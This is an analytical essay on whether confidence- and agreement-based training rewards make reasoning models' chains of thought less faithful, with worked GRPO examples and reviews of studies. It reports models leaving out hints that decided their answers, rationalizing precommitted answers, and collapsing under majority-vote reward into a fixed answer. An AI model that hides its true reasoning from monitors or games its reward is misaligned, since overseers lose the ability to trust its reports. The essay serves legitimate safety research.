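# Whether intrinsic rewards for reasoning would make chains of thought less honest

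## How reasoning models are rewarded and what makes a chain of thought honest

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers a question. On a mathematics problem, the model may set up an equation, try a substitution, find a mistake and start again before it gives a number. Models solve harder problems when they write a chain of thought, and it is useful for oversight because people can read it. A monitor is a person or a second model that reads chains of thought to detect errors or misbehaviour.

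Models learn to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make better-scored attempts more likely. The score usually comes from outside the model, most often from a check of the final answer. Researchers have also begun to use scores that need no answer key because they are based only on the model's own confidence or on how well its answers agree with one another. Critics argue that these scores favour justifications that sound settled and suppress doubt in the visible reasoning. Defenders reply that confidence tends to go with being right, so it can serve as a training signal. Others hold that answer keys do the same harm. Judging these positions requires knowing what each reward measures and what "honest" can mean for a chain of thought.

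### From a score to a changed model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next token from that distribution. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write $q$ for the question, $o$ for the output (chain of thought and answer together) and $\pi_\theta(o\mid q)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that output. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the direction of each adjustment to the weights as

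$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\hat A(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o\mid q)\right].$$

The gradient on the right is the direction of change in the weights that would make the output $o$ more probable. The advantage, $\hat A$, measures how much better this output scored than some baseline. The update makes the output more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, regardless of where the score came from.

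The baseline has to come from somewhere, and a common choice is the model's other attempts at the same question. This is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The program samples a group of $G$ attempts at one question, scores them $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and computes

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

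Suppose the right answer is 15 and the model makes eight attempts, three ending in 15 and five in 12. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.77. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from the question. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy.

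Dividing by the standard deviation also produces larger advantages for questions on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If only one of eight attempts is right, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 for each right attempt when four are right.

How the method spreads an advantage over an output matters more for the reasoning text. In the basic version in *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. If a chain of thought goes wrong in the middle but recovers by luck and ends in the correct answer, 15, training makes all its sentences more likely, including the wrong turn. A careful chain with a slip in its last line becomes less likely throughout. *DeepSeekMath* also tests scoring each step with a separate trained model, so that parts of one output can receive different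 advantages, but training on final outcomes remains the simpler and more familiar design.

### Where the reward comes from

An external reward comes from outside the model. The simplest kind is based on an answer key. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it as in the example above, with 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. For programs, a test suite can provide the reward. Where no such check exists, developers use a reward model trained on human judgments, or a second language model as judge. The best-known model trained with external rewards is DeepSeek-R1, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the researchers trained its forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero,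 with one reward for accuracy and another for format.

An intrinsic reward uses only the model's own outputs or probabilities. In older work on reinforcement learning, the word "intrinsic" refers to rewards for curiosity. Yang and colleagues note that these can have the opposite effect to rewards for confidence, because they push a system towards the unfamiliar rather than towards what it already prefers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts intrinsic rewards into two families. Certainty rewards rise as the model's next-token probabilities become more concentrated. Agreement rewards, which the paper calls ensemble-based, go to attempts that match the model's other attempts. The paper's analysis doesn't cover methods in which a model grades its own answers in words. These are hard to classify, because a judgment in words may draw on standards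 that people supplied.

The certainty reward that has drawn the most attention is self-certainty. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, made it the only reward in a method they named Intuitor, and reported mathematics scores close to those from an answer key. For an output of $|o|$ tokens and a vocabulary $\mathcal V$, it is

$$\text{self-certainty}(o\mid q)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_i\big)=-\frac{1}{|o|\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal V}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\,p_i(j)\big).$$

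Here $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution over possible tokens at position $i$, and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The score is zero when $p_i$ is uniform and grows as the probabilities become more uneven.

Token-level entropy is the more traditional measure. The entropy of one distribution, and the reward that several methods build from it, are

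$$H(p_i)=-\sum_{j\in\mathcal V}p_i(j)\log p_i(j),\qquad r_{\text{ent}}(o)=-\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}H(p_i).$$

Entropy is low when the model puts most of the probability on one or a few possible next tokens, so the reward is the negative of the average entropy. Some versions use the sum instead of the average. A sum favours short outputs, because every further uncertain token lowers the reward. With an average, a model can raise its reward by padding the text with tokens that are easy to predict.

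Both formulas reward concentration, but they can rank the same distributions differently. An imaginary vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show it (natural logarithms):

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 2.42 | 0.71 |

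In the last row, the model splits most of its probability between two tokens, so its entropy is four times that of the row above. But its self-certainty is the highest in the table, because that measure averages over the whole vocabulary and so depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to the unlikely tokens, of which a real vocabulary has tens of thousands. The name "self-certainty" is therefore slightly misleading, since a model can score high on it when two continuations are about equally likely.

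The standard agreement reward is majority voting. The program extracts the final answer from each attempt, finds the most frequent one, and pays

$$r_{\text{maj}}(o_i)=\mathbf 1\{\mathrm{ans}(o_i)=\mathrm{maj}(o_1,\dots,o_G)\},$$

which is 1 for attempts that gave the most frequent answer and 0 for the rest. (Strictly it is a plurality vote, as Zhao and colleagues observe: the winning answer need not have half the votes.) In the example with eight attempts, the vote goes to 12. The five wrong attempts now have an advantage of +0.77 and the three right ones −1.29, exactly the figures from the answer key with the signs exchanged. Had the majority been right, the vote and the key would have given identical advantages, and nobody would have had to write the key.

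The rewards also differ in which tokens they score. Self-certainty and token-level entropy are computed over the whole output, so the wording of the reasoning can raise or lower the reward. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained did not have to separate their reasoning from their answer. Majority voting, like an answer key, scores only the answer, so every chain of thought that reaches the most popular answer gets the same reward. Both families have exceptions. He and colleagues list one certainty reward, RLSF, that uses only the tokens of the answer (it measures the gap between the two most probable tokens at each position), and one agreement reward, CoVo, that also uses the consistency of intermediate steps. Whichever tokens set the score, GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token in the output, so even a reward that scores only the answer changes the reasoning.

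All intrinsic rewards rest on the assumption that confidence or consensus goes with correctness. He et al. argue that these rewards all have the same effect, called sharpening, which makes outputs the model already favoured more likely, whether they are right or wrong.

### What confidence means for a model

Confidence is partly a feeling in people, but nothing in the training methods requires a model to have that feeling, so a model's "felt confidence" needs a measurable stand-in. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) treats confidence as an estimate of the probability that a chosen answer is correct. Three quantities could serve as that estimate. The first is the probability that the model assigns to its tokens, which certainty rewards use. The second is agreement across attempts. If five of eight attempts end in 12, the model's confidence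 in 12 is 62.5%. The third is the percentage that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, about nine should be right. If only six are right, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Ten answers are a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 90% would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time. No single answer can show that a model is overconfident, because a calibrated model also gets about one in ten wrong at 90% confidence.

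A confidence score should be calibrated and should also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the model had put 60% on each of the ten answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't have helped identify the four wrong ones. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

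On these measures the stand-ins differ. Kumaran, of Google DeepMind, asked models a question and had them rate their confidence, then in a later step asked them either to commit to the answer or to reply "I don't know". In four models without a chain of thought, the probability of the answer token predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for the stated confidence. The stated confidence predicted whether a model would commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark on which the models in this part of the experiment were right only 29% to 49% of the time. Similarly, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of three to nine billion parameters that state nearly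 maximal confidence in over 90% of cases whether or not they are right, while their token entropy separates right answers from wrong ones much better.

Token probabilities are not always a better guide to correctness than the confidence a model states. In Kumaran's tests of reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of the seven comparisons he could make. He suggests that uncertainty in these models is distributed along the chain of thought, so the probability of the final answer token captures only a small part of it. His measure also differs from the one used in certainty rewards, which average over the whole output. Stated confidence still predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark. The earlier comparisons reviewed in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also conflict,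 with some favouring stated confidence, others token probabilities and others agreement among samples. The paper's own experiments suggest that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical.

*Oops, Wait* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It reports that in reasoning models, the difference in token probability between correct and incorrect continuations is strongly and positively correlated with the model's stated confidence, with a correlation of 0.99 for one model, R1-32B. The rank correlation for that model is exactly 1, which is easier to get from a few grouped values than from many individual chains, so I would not take the 0.99 to mean that the two agree on any given question.

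Token confidence is also confounded by chain length. On the chains in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), much of what a filter based on token confidence picked up was the length of the chain, and shorter chains are more often correct. The names of measures in this literature can also mislead. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" for the distribution over the digits of a stated confidence, and "self-consistency" for the average stated confidence among the attempts that agreed. The self-consistency score was off by an average of 17.6 points for questions close to the training data and 30.5 points for questions further away. Extra training for calibration reduced these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points.

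### Four things that "honest" may mean

The simplest requirement for a chain of thought is that its steps be true. For example, its equations should follow from one another, any theorem it quotes should exist, and its dates should be right. A reader can check these things without knowing anything about the model.

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the process that produced the answer, even if that process was mistaken. A model that applies a wrong rule and writes that rule down has therefore reasoned faithfully. If a model instead takes its answer from a hint in the question and then writes a valid proof, its chain of thought is unfaithful, even though the steps are true. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested faithfulness by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When the hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of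 cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, the set-up was contrived, and the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed a chain of thought to answer them. The experiment still shows that fluent reasoning can leave out what decided the answer.

Honesty can also mean expressing doubt that matches the chance of error. Chains of thought express doubt in phrases such as "wait", "I am not sure" or "let me check that again", and the idea of calibration can apply to these phrases as it does to numbers. Across many questions, chains that express doubt should end in wrong answers more often than chains that do not, and a model that errs four times in ten should not sound certain every time. A chain whose steps are all true can still fail this standard if the model guessed a correct result and presented it as certain.

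Finally, one might require only that a monitor can learn something from the text, which depends on the monitor as much as on the model. A monitor could not use a faithful record written in private shorthand, which is why Anthropic lists legibility as a separate requirement. An unfaithful chain may still be informative. In the hint experiment, unfaithful chains were on average substantially longer than faithful ones, so an unusually long justification was some evidence of unfaithfulness even though its content was misleading.

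A training reward can affect these four properties differently, so evidence about one cannot replace evidence about the others. Rewarding answers that match an answer key might make the steps more accurate without making them more faithful, and rewarding certainty might remove expressions of doubt without changing accuracy.

### Lying, confabulation and self-deception

When a chain of thought misreports how the model reached its answer, the model may be lying, confabulating or deceiving itself. Anthropic compares its test to handing a student a note before an exam that gives the answer to a question. Suppose the student gives that answer with a derivation and does not mention the note. If she knows that the note decided her answer and writes the derivation to hide this, she is lying. If the note swayed her without her noticing, and she sincerely believes that the derivation was her reason,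 she is confabulating, which means that her account is false but she does not intend to deceive. Now suppose that her own rough work pointed to a different answer, but she wants to believe that she solved the problem herself, so she avoids looking at the rough work again and comes to believe it. She is then deceiving herself, because she maintains a false belief, despite evidence she has, for the reward of believing it.

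Lying, confabulation and self-deception can all produce the same chain of thought, so a test that counts how often a model mentions a hint can't show why the model left it out. It is also unclear which of a model's internal states would count as knowing, sincerely believing or wanting to believe. The cause still matters in practice. A liar knows the true account and might reveal it under questioning, but a confabulator doesn't know it, so further questions are likely to produce more confabulation. A self-deceiver had contrary evidence at some point, and a monitor might find it if the rough work is still in the chain of thought.

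## The argument that rewarding confidence or coherence selects for rationalization

Rationalization, or motivated reasoning, is reasoning that works towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours. The argument that intrinsic rewards encourage it in models has four premises:

1. An intrinsic reward never consults the truth.
2. Chains of thought that pause, branch or reconsider tend to have higher entropy, so they score lower.
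3. Training therefore makes committed chains more common.
4. The cheapest way to produce a coherent chain is to fix the conclusion first and then write steps that support it.

If all four hold, these rewards will produce models that write justifications that look like derivations. The argument doesn't require the model to want anything. People may drift towards comfortable thoughts because they feel good, but the training program selects a model's chains of thought by making some more probable than others.

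None of the papers behind these premises makes the whole argument. Yang and colleagues point out that certainty rewards don't measure truth, since they are computed from the model's predictions without a reference answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, make the same point about majority voting, which encourages consistent outputs whether or not they are correct.

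*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured entropy token by token and found that most tokens in a chain of thought had low entropy. The minority with high entropy often included words such as "wait", "however" and "unless". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connect this finding to training in *No Free Lunch*. They argue that rewarding certainty lowers entropy, which removes such words, and that models then settle on their first idea too soon. They call the result overconfidence, but they don't claim that it makes the model's stated reasons false.

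*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to the premise that models fix the conclusion first. It describes models that choose an answer early and then write reasoning to justify it, but they did so because of hints and faulty answer checks, not intrinsic rewards.

### What a certainty reward selects

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and only the last two reach the right answer. The self-certainty scores below are invented, with a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 1.58.

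| Attempt | Self-certainty | Answer | Advantage from self-certainty | Advantage from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | wrong | +1.26 | −1 |
| 2 | 23 | wrong | +0.63 | −1 |
| 3 | 21 | right | −0.63 | +1 |
| 4 | 20 | right | −1.26 | +1 |

Every sign is the opposite of what an answer key would give, and training most strongly reinforces the most confident wrong attempt. If the confident attempts had been correct, the signs would have matched the answer key's.

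Even if all four attempts are correct, self-certainty still gives an advantage of +1.26 to the smoothest chain and −1.26 to the most hesitant, whereas an answer key gives each an advantage of zero. The size of the gap between scores hardly matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so scores of 22.02, 22.01, 21.99 and 21.98 produce the same four advantages. When the answers agree, small differences in how predictable the text is therefore determine which chains become more likely.

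However, hesitation lowers the score less directly than the argument suggests. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 to "So" and 0.3 to "Wait". The entropy at that position is 0.61 whichever word the model samples, and self-certainty also depends only on the distribution. A chain that continues with "Wait" therefore scores lower only if the text after it is harder to predict, which may well be the case when the model starts looking for another method. A different certainty reward, trajectory-level entropy, uses the average log-probability of the sampled tokens. It penalizes "Wait" directly, because "So" contributes ln 0.7 = −0.36 and "Wait" contributes ln 0.3 = −1.20.

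High entropy is also a poor marker of doubt. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* lists "thus", "since" and "because" among the high-entropy words, and these carry an argument forward. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with planning tokens, which it identifies by their role in steering the reasoning. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others marked places where the model could have phrased or calculated the same step in several ways. A model could therefore raise its certainty score considerably by standardizing its wording, while reconsidering its reasoning just as often.

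### The entropy propositions

*No Free Lunch* supports the step from reward to lower entropy with three propositions, one for each certainty reward that it studies. Two of them rest on a lemma from earlier work, which approximates how one update changes the entropy of a model:

$$H(\pi^{k+1})-H(\pi^{k})\approx-\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi^k(\cdot\mid s)}\big(\log\pi^k(a\mid s),\ \theta^{k+1}_{s,a}-\theta^{k}_{s,a}\big).$$

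Here $\pi^k$ is the model after $k$ updates, $s$ is a situation, $a$ is an option in that situation, and $\theta_{s,a}$ is the parameter that sets the option's probability. Entropy falls when an update mostly raises the parameters of options that were already likely. The lemma assumes a "tabular softmax" policy, in which every option in every situation has its own parameter, so training can change one without changing the others.

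For token-level entropy, the proposition follows from the definition of the reward. The expected reward is the negative of the model's average entropy, so maximizing the reward minimizes the entropy.

The proof for self-certainty takes the derivative of the reward with respect to each parameter and gets $\pi(a\mid s)-1/|\mathcal Y|$, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of options. Options that are more likely than under a uniform distribution gain, and the others lose. Substituting this into the lemma gives

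$$H(\pi^{k+1})-H(\pi^{k})\approx-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi^k,\ \pi^k\big)\le 0,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The covariance can't be negative, because the logarithm of a number rises with the number.

The proposition on trajectory-level entropy has the additional assumption that training uses the natural policy gradient, which changes each parameter by the learning rate times the advantage. Entropy then falls if likely outputs have higher advantages, as one would expect when the reward is itself a log-probability.

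These results describe real training less well than they appear to. A neural network has no separate parameter for each option, so an update that favours one output also changes many others. GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward but uses it as a fixed weight on the gradient of the output's log-probability, so the self-certainty proof describes a different update from the one used in practice. The proof for trajectory-level entropy also has a gap when outputs differ in length. A 10-token output with a total log-probability of −5 is more likely than a 100-token output with a total of −20, but the longer output gets the higher reward because its average per token is higher (−0.2 against −0.5).

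Entropy fell steadily in the paper's training runs, so the conclusion may hold even in cases the proofs don't cover. But the propositions concern entropy, not expressed doubt. To connect the two, the paper counts occurrences of 14 "transitional words". The list includes "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively", but also "suppose", "assume", "if", "let" and "recall", which are common in confident mathematics.

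### What an agreement reward selects

Majority voting pushes towards commitment by another route, which He and colleagues work out in detail. They start from a standard objective: the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. For a fixed reward $r$, the best model under this objective takes each output's probability in the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to outputs with the favoured answer and 0 to the rest. If the favoured answer starts with probability $p$, it therefore moves to

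$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)}.$$

Suppose a wrong answer has 60% of the probability, the right answer has 40%, and the step size $1/\beta$ is 1. The wrong answer wins the vote, and its probability rises to $0.6e/(0.6e+0.4)$, or about 80%. If the program repeats the step twice, each time using the latest model as the new reference, the probability rises to 92% and then 97%. Each step multiplies the odds in favour of the leading answer by $e$, whether or not that answer is right.

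The sharpening theorem generalizes this example. The probability of the favoured answer approaches 1, and if each update reaches the optimum, the remaining gap is eventually multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each step. Real updates move only part of the way to the optimum, so the probability approaches 1 more slowly.

The theorem assumes that every update makes at least a minimum amount of progress and that the majority answer never changes. The second assumption is safest when the model makes many attempts at each question. He and colleagues checked it with 1,024 attempts, and the majority never changed in 200 iterations. With only eight attempts, their default, an answer with a true probability of 60% loses the vote to a single rival about 17% of the time and ties about 23% of the time. Early votes can therefore push the model toward either answer.

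*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion about majority voting, that the probability of the model's most probable response goes to 1 whether or not the response is right. The result is harder to extend to other intrinsic rewards, for which He and colleagues offer only a proof sketch. The sketch relies on more probable outputs receiving higher rewards, so it leaves out self-certainty, on which an improbable output can also score high. They have therefore proved their claim that all intrinsic methods sharpen the model's initial preferences only for majority voting. They expect it to hold for the other methods and support this with training runs.

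The theorem also treats each question separately. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) calls He and colleagues' account "prompt-level" in this sense. A network shares its weights across questions, so a wrong vote on one question doesn't determine what the model learns about others.

The theorem's limiting distribution is its most relevant result for rationalization. In the limit, chains that lead to other answers disappear, but chains that lead to the favoured answer keep their original proportions. A hesitant chain that ends in 12 therefore does not become less common relative to a confident chain that ends in 12. Doubt may still become rarer overall. Suppose a quarter of the chains that reach the favoured answer express doubt, and half of the other chains do. If the favoured answer starts at 60%, doubt appears in 35% of all chains before training and in 25% at the limit, although the reward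 never depended on doubt.

### Coherent chains can be doubtful

A reward for confidence need not reward coherence, or vice versa, though the argument often treats the two as the same. Suppose two methods give 12 and a third gives 15, and the model writes that it can't find the error in the third method but that 12 is more likely. The chain is coherent, partly because it admits this doubt. Majority voting gives it full reward if 12 is the most frequent answer. A token-level certainty reward may score it lower, because each change of method makes the text harder to predict. A chain that repeats one stock sentence can be highly predictable without being coherent.

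A model's final answers can agree across attempts while the text before them has very high entropy. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the optimal policy under a majority-voting reward is to give the same response to every question, since all attempts then agree. When they trained a mathematics model for long enough, its reward jumped while its accuracy collapsed. It wrote an essentially random, high-entropy string of tokens, followed by the same final answer almost regardless of the question. A reward for certainty would have given such text a low score.

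### Is fixing the conclusion the cheapest route?

The collapsed model fixed its conclusion in advance, as the argument predicts, but it wrote no steps to support it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a stranger example from a three-billion-parameter model trained on science questions with majority voting. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All its attempts gave the answer 0, so they all received the full reward.

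This is close to the opposite of rationalization. The reasoning pointed to the right answer and the final answer contradicted it, which any reader could see. A vote on final answers doesn't reward supporting steps, and repeating one answer is easier than also tailoring a justification for it each time. Both cases come from training that had already failed, so they don't rule out rationalization at an earlier stage, but they show that training can produce agreement on a fixed answer without it.

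The premise is more plausible when the reward depends on the reasoning itself. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* introduced CoVo, whose reward uses the consistency of intermediate steps as well as the final answers. If such a reward counts steps as consistent when they already point to the chain's final answer, a chain that points to one answer from the first line has an advantage over one that switches answers partway. A model could then earn reward by choosing an answer early and arguing for it.

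Rewarding confidence on the answer tokens alone may create a similar incentive. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and found that a chain of thought raised their confidence in the answer on average. The paper attributes this to the model's commitment to its own reasoning rather than to lower uncertainty about being right. Confidence tended to be lower after longer chains but higher after chains that mentioned the final answer more often. Under a reward such as RLSF, which measures confidence only on the answer tokens, a model might therefore earn more by stating its conclusion early and repeating it. This is still a prediction, because the evidence is a correlation in models that had not trained on such a reward.

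A certainty reward on the whole text can work against rationalization. A model that derives 12 when the algebra gives 15 has to write at least one false step, and a model that is good at algebra gives false steps a low probability, so the forced derivation should score worse than the natural one. This protection is weakest where the model doesn't know the correct step, or where several justifications sound equally natural, as on many questions of history or policy. Most of the training experiments were in mathematics, so their results are a poor guide to those questions.

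Models can certainly write reasoning to fit an answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) is about reasoning traces that "merely justify precommitted answers". Zhang, Liu and colleagues show what such chains can look like from the inside. They used mathematics problems with three kinds of shortcut:

- an open hint, in which a sentence attributed the answer to a Stanford professor;
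- a hidden hint, in which the question's index number was the answer;
- a faulty answer check, which also accepted any number divisible by five.

The researchers counted a chain as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the fault. They then cut each chain at successive points and estimated how confident the model already was in an answer. Confidence tended to be high near the start of shortcut chains and to build gradually in the others. When confidence was measured by agreement among sampled answers, this pattern separated the two kinds of chain with an AUROC of 0.70 for open hints, 0.92 for hidden hints and 0.94 for the faulty check. The AUROC was lower on programming problems, between 0.62 and 0.74.

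So early commitment and rationalized reasoning do occur together. But the models had an outside reason to commit, and the faulty check and hidden hints worked through external rewards. The experiment also measured confidence in the eventual answer, whereas self-certainty measures how concentrated the model's predictions are throughout the text. The two can differ because a model can give one answer a high probability while spreading its predictions across many ways to word the argument.

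### Lower entropy without false reasons, and doubt as ritual

Even a large fall in entropy doesn't make a chain of thought unfaithful. A model that has learned to apply the right identity immediately will write a shorter and more certain solution, and that identity may be what produced the answer. Overconfident errors can be faithful too. *No Free Lunch* describes a model trained on token-level entropy that had to find the remainder of a polynomial. It reduced the powers correctly and collected the terms $5x+7x-12x-8x-5x$, but added them up to $-5x$ instead of $-13x$ and gave the wrong answer without checking. The error is visible in the chain, and nothing there suggests that the model chose its conclusion in advance.

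Words of doubt can also survive after they have stopped meaning anything. The first token of "Wait, let me double-check that" may be hard to predict, but the rest of the phrase is nearly automatic. Suppose a chain of 400 tokens has an average entropy of 0.20, and the model adds a stock passage of 20 tokens that promises a check and repeats the result. If the first added token has an entropy of 1.0 and the others 0.05, the average over the whole chain falls to about 0.195, so a reward for low average entropy goes up. A reward for low total entropy would go down. A model trained on the average could learn to perform a check in the same place every time, whether or not the solution was in doubt. Counting such phrases would show no loss of expressed doubt, but they would no longer help a monitor distinguish unreliable answers from reliable ones.

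### How far a drift penalty helps

In principle, a penalty for drifting from the starting model limits both the loss of doubt and the concentration on one answer. In the agreement example, the wrong answer reached 97% because each step used the latest model as its reference. If the starting model remains the reference, the optimum for $\beta=1$ stays at 80% no matter how long training continues.

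The penalties used in practice are far weaker. He et al. tested majority voting with a penalty of $\beta=0.005$, which delayed collapse by only about 40 training steps. By their formula, a penalty of that strength lets the odds of the leading answer grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, so it sets no practical limit. Keeping the wrong answer in the example below 65% would require a $\beta$ of about 4.7, more than 900 times as large, which would also prevent a right answer that started at 60% from rising above 65%.

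## The argument that a model's own confidence is a sound teacher

Defenders of certainty rewards claim that a model's more confident answers are correct often enough for the model to learn from them, though Zhao and four colleagues concede that self-certainty doesn't guarantee correctness. Language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar or difficult problems, and three of the five researchers had earlier found that self-certainty worked well for picking strong answers from many candidates. If so, reinforcing the more confident attempts should on balance reinforce the better ones.

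The practical argument for training a model on its own confidence is that outside checks are scarce. Advanced mathematics needs answer keys written by experts, programs need thorough test suites, and many open-ended questions have neither. He and colleagues add that reliable answers will become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human expertise.

Zhao et al. also, in effect, reply to the charge of rationalization. A model can raise its confidence by working through a problem in more detail, because a conclusion is easier to predict when the steps before it lead there. On this view, a certainty reward encourages explanation, which improves the answer.

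### Intuitor against an answer key

Zhao and colleagues first trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B (1.5 and 3 billion parameters), on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, which come from math competitions. The models made seven attempts at each problem, and GRPO turned the self-certainty scores into advantages. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models with an answer key, and the 3B model also with majority voting. They later tried larger models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. GSM8K contains school word problems, LiveCodeBench tests writing programs, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting the output of a short program.

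| Model and reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| 3B, answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| 3B, majority voting | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| 3B, self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| 7B, answer key | 82.9 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| 7B, self-certainty | 87.3 | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| 14B, answer key | 91.7 | 75.8 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
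| 14B, self-certainty | 92.3 | 77.0 | 30.0 | 56.0 |

The mathematics scores are the defenders' best evidence. The 3B model, trained without seeing any answers, made most of the gains it made when trained with the answer key, and the larger models did at least as well without the key as with it. Training the 3B model on random rewards, as a control, severely damaged it, so training alone doesn't explain the gains.

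The lead on LiveCodeBench is less secure. It disappears in the larger models, and in the 3B model it depends on the drift penalty. With no penalty, the 3B model scored 8.1%, below the starting model's 9.3%. Some of the gain may also come from simply attempting the task. On one programming problem, the model returned only the empty template at training steps 0, 10 and 20, wrote a wrong program at step 30 and solved it at step 40. In other examples, the model trained with the answer key returned the empty template or refused to help.

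The models also learned quickly from self-certainty. After ten updates, the 3B model trained on it solved 81.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 75.8% for the one trained with an answer key. One reason may be that self-certainty gives every attempt a different score, while an answer key provides no training signal when all the attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong. By the end of training, the self-certainty model had slipped to 79.2%, while the answer-key model had risen to 82.6%. The slip is small enough to be noise, but the self-certainty model made nearly all its progress on these problems in the first ten of 58 updates.

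This suggests using confidence early and an answer key later. One pass through the data with self-certainty followed by one with the key gave 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with the key. Averaging the advantages from self-certainty and the key throughout training did no better than the key alone.

### Longer reasoning, and what it explains

The 3B model wrote considerably longer solutions when trained with self-certainty than when trained with the answer key, while training with majority voting hardly lengthened them. On programming problems, the model trained with self-certainty often wrote a plan before the code. Asked to count passengers over 60, for example, it listed four steps and then gave a program, while the model trained with the answer key gave the same program with no plan.

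These results count against the idea that a certainty reward must make reasoning terse, but they don't show that the added text produced the answer. When Zhao et al. trained the 3B model on programming problems, it also learned to explain its code after writing it. The explanation comes too late to improve the code, but it can still raise the average self-certainty, because a description of an existing program is fairly easy to predict.

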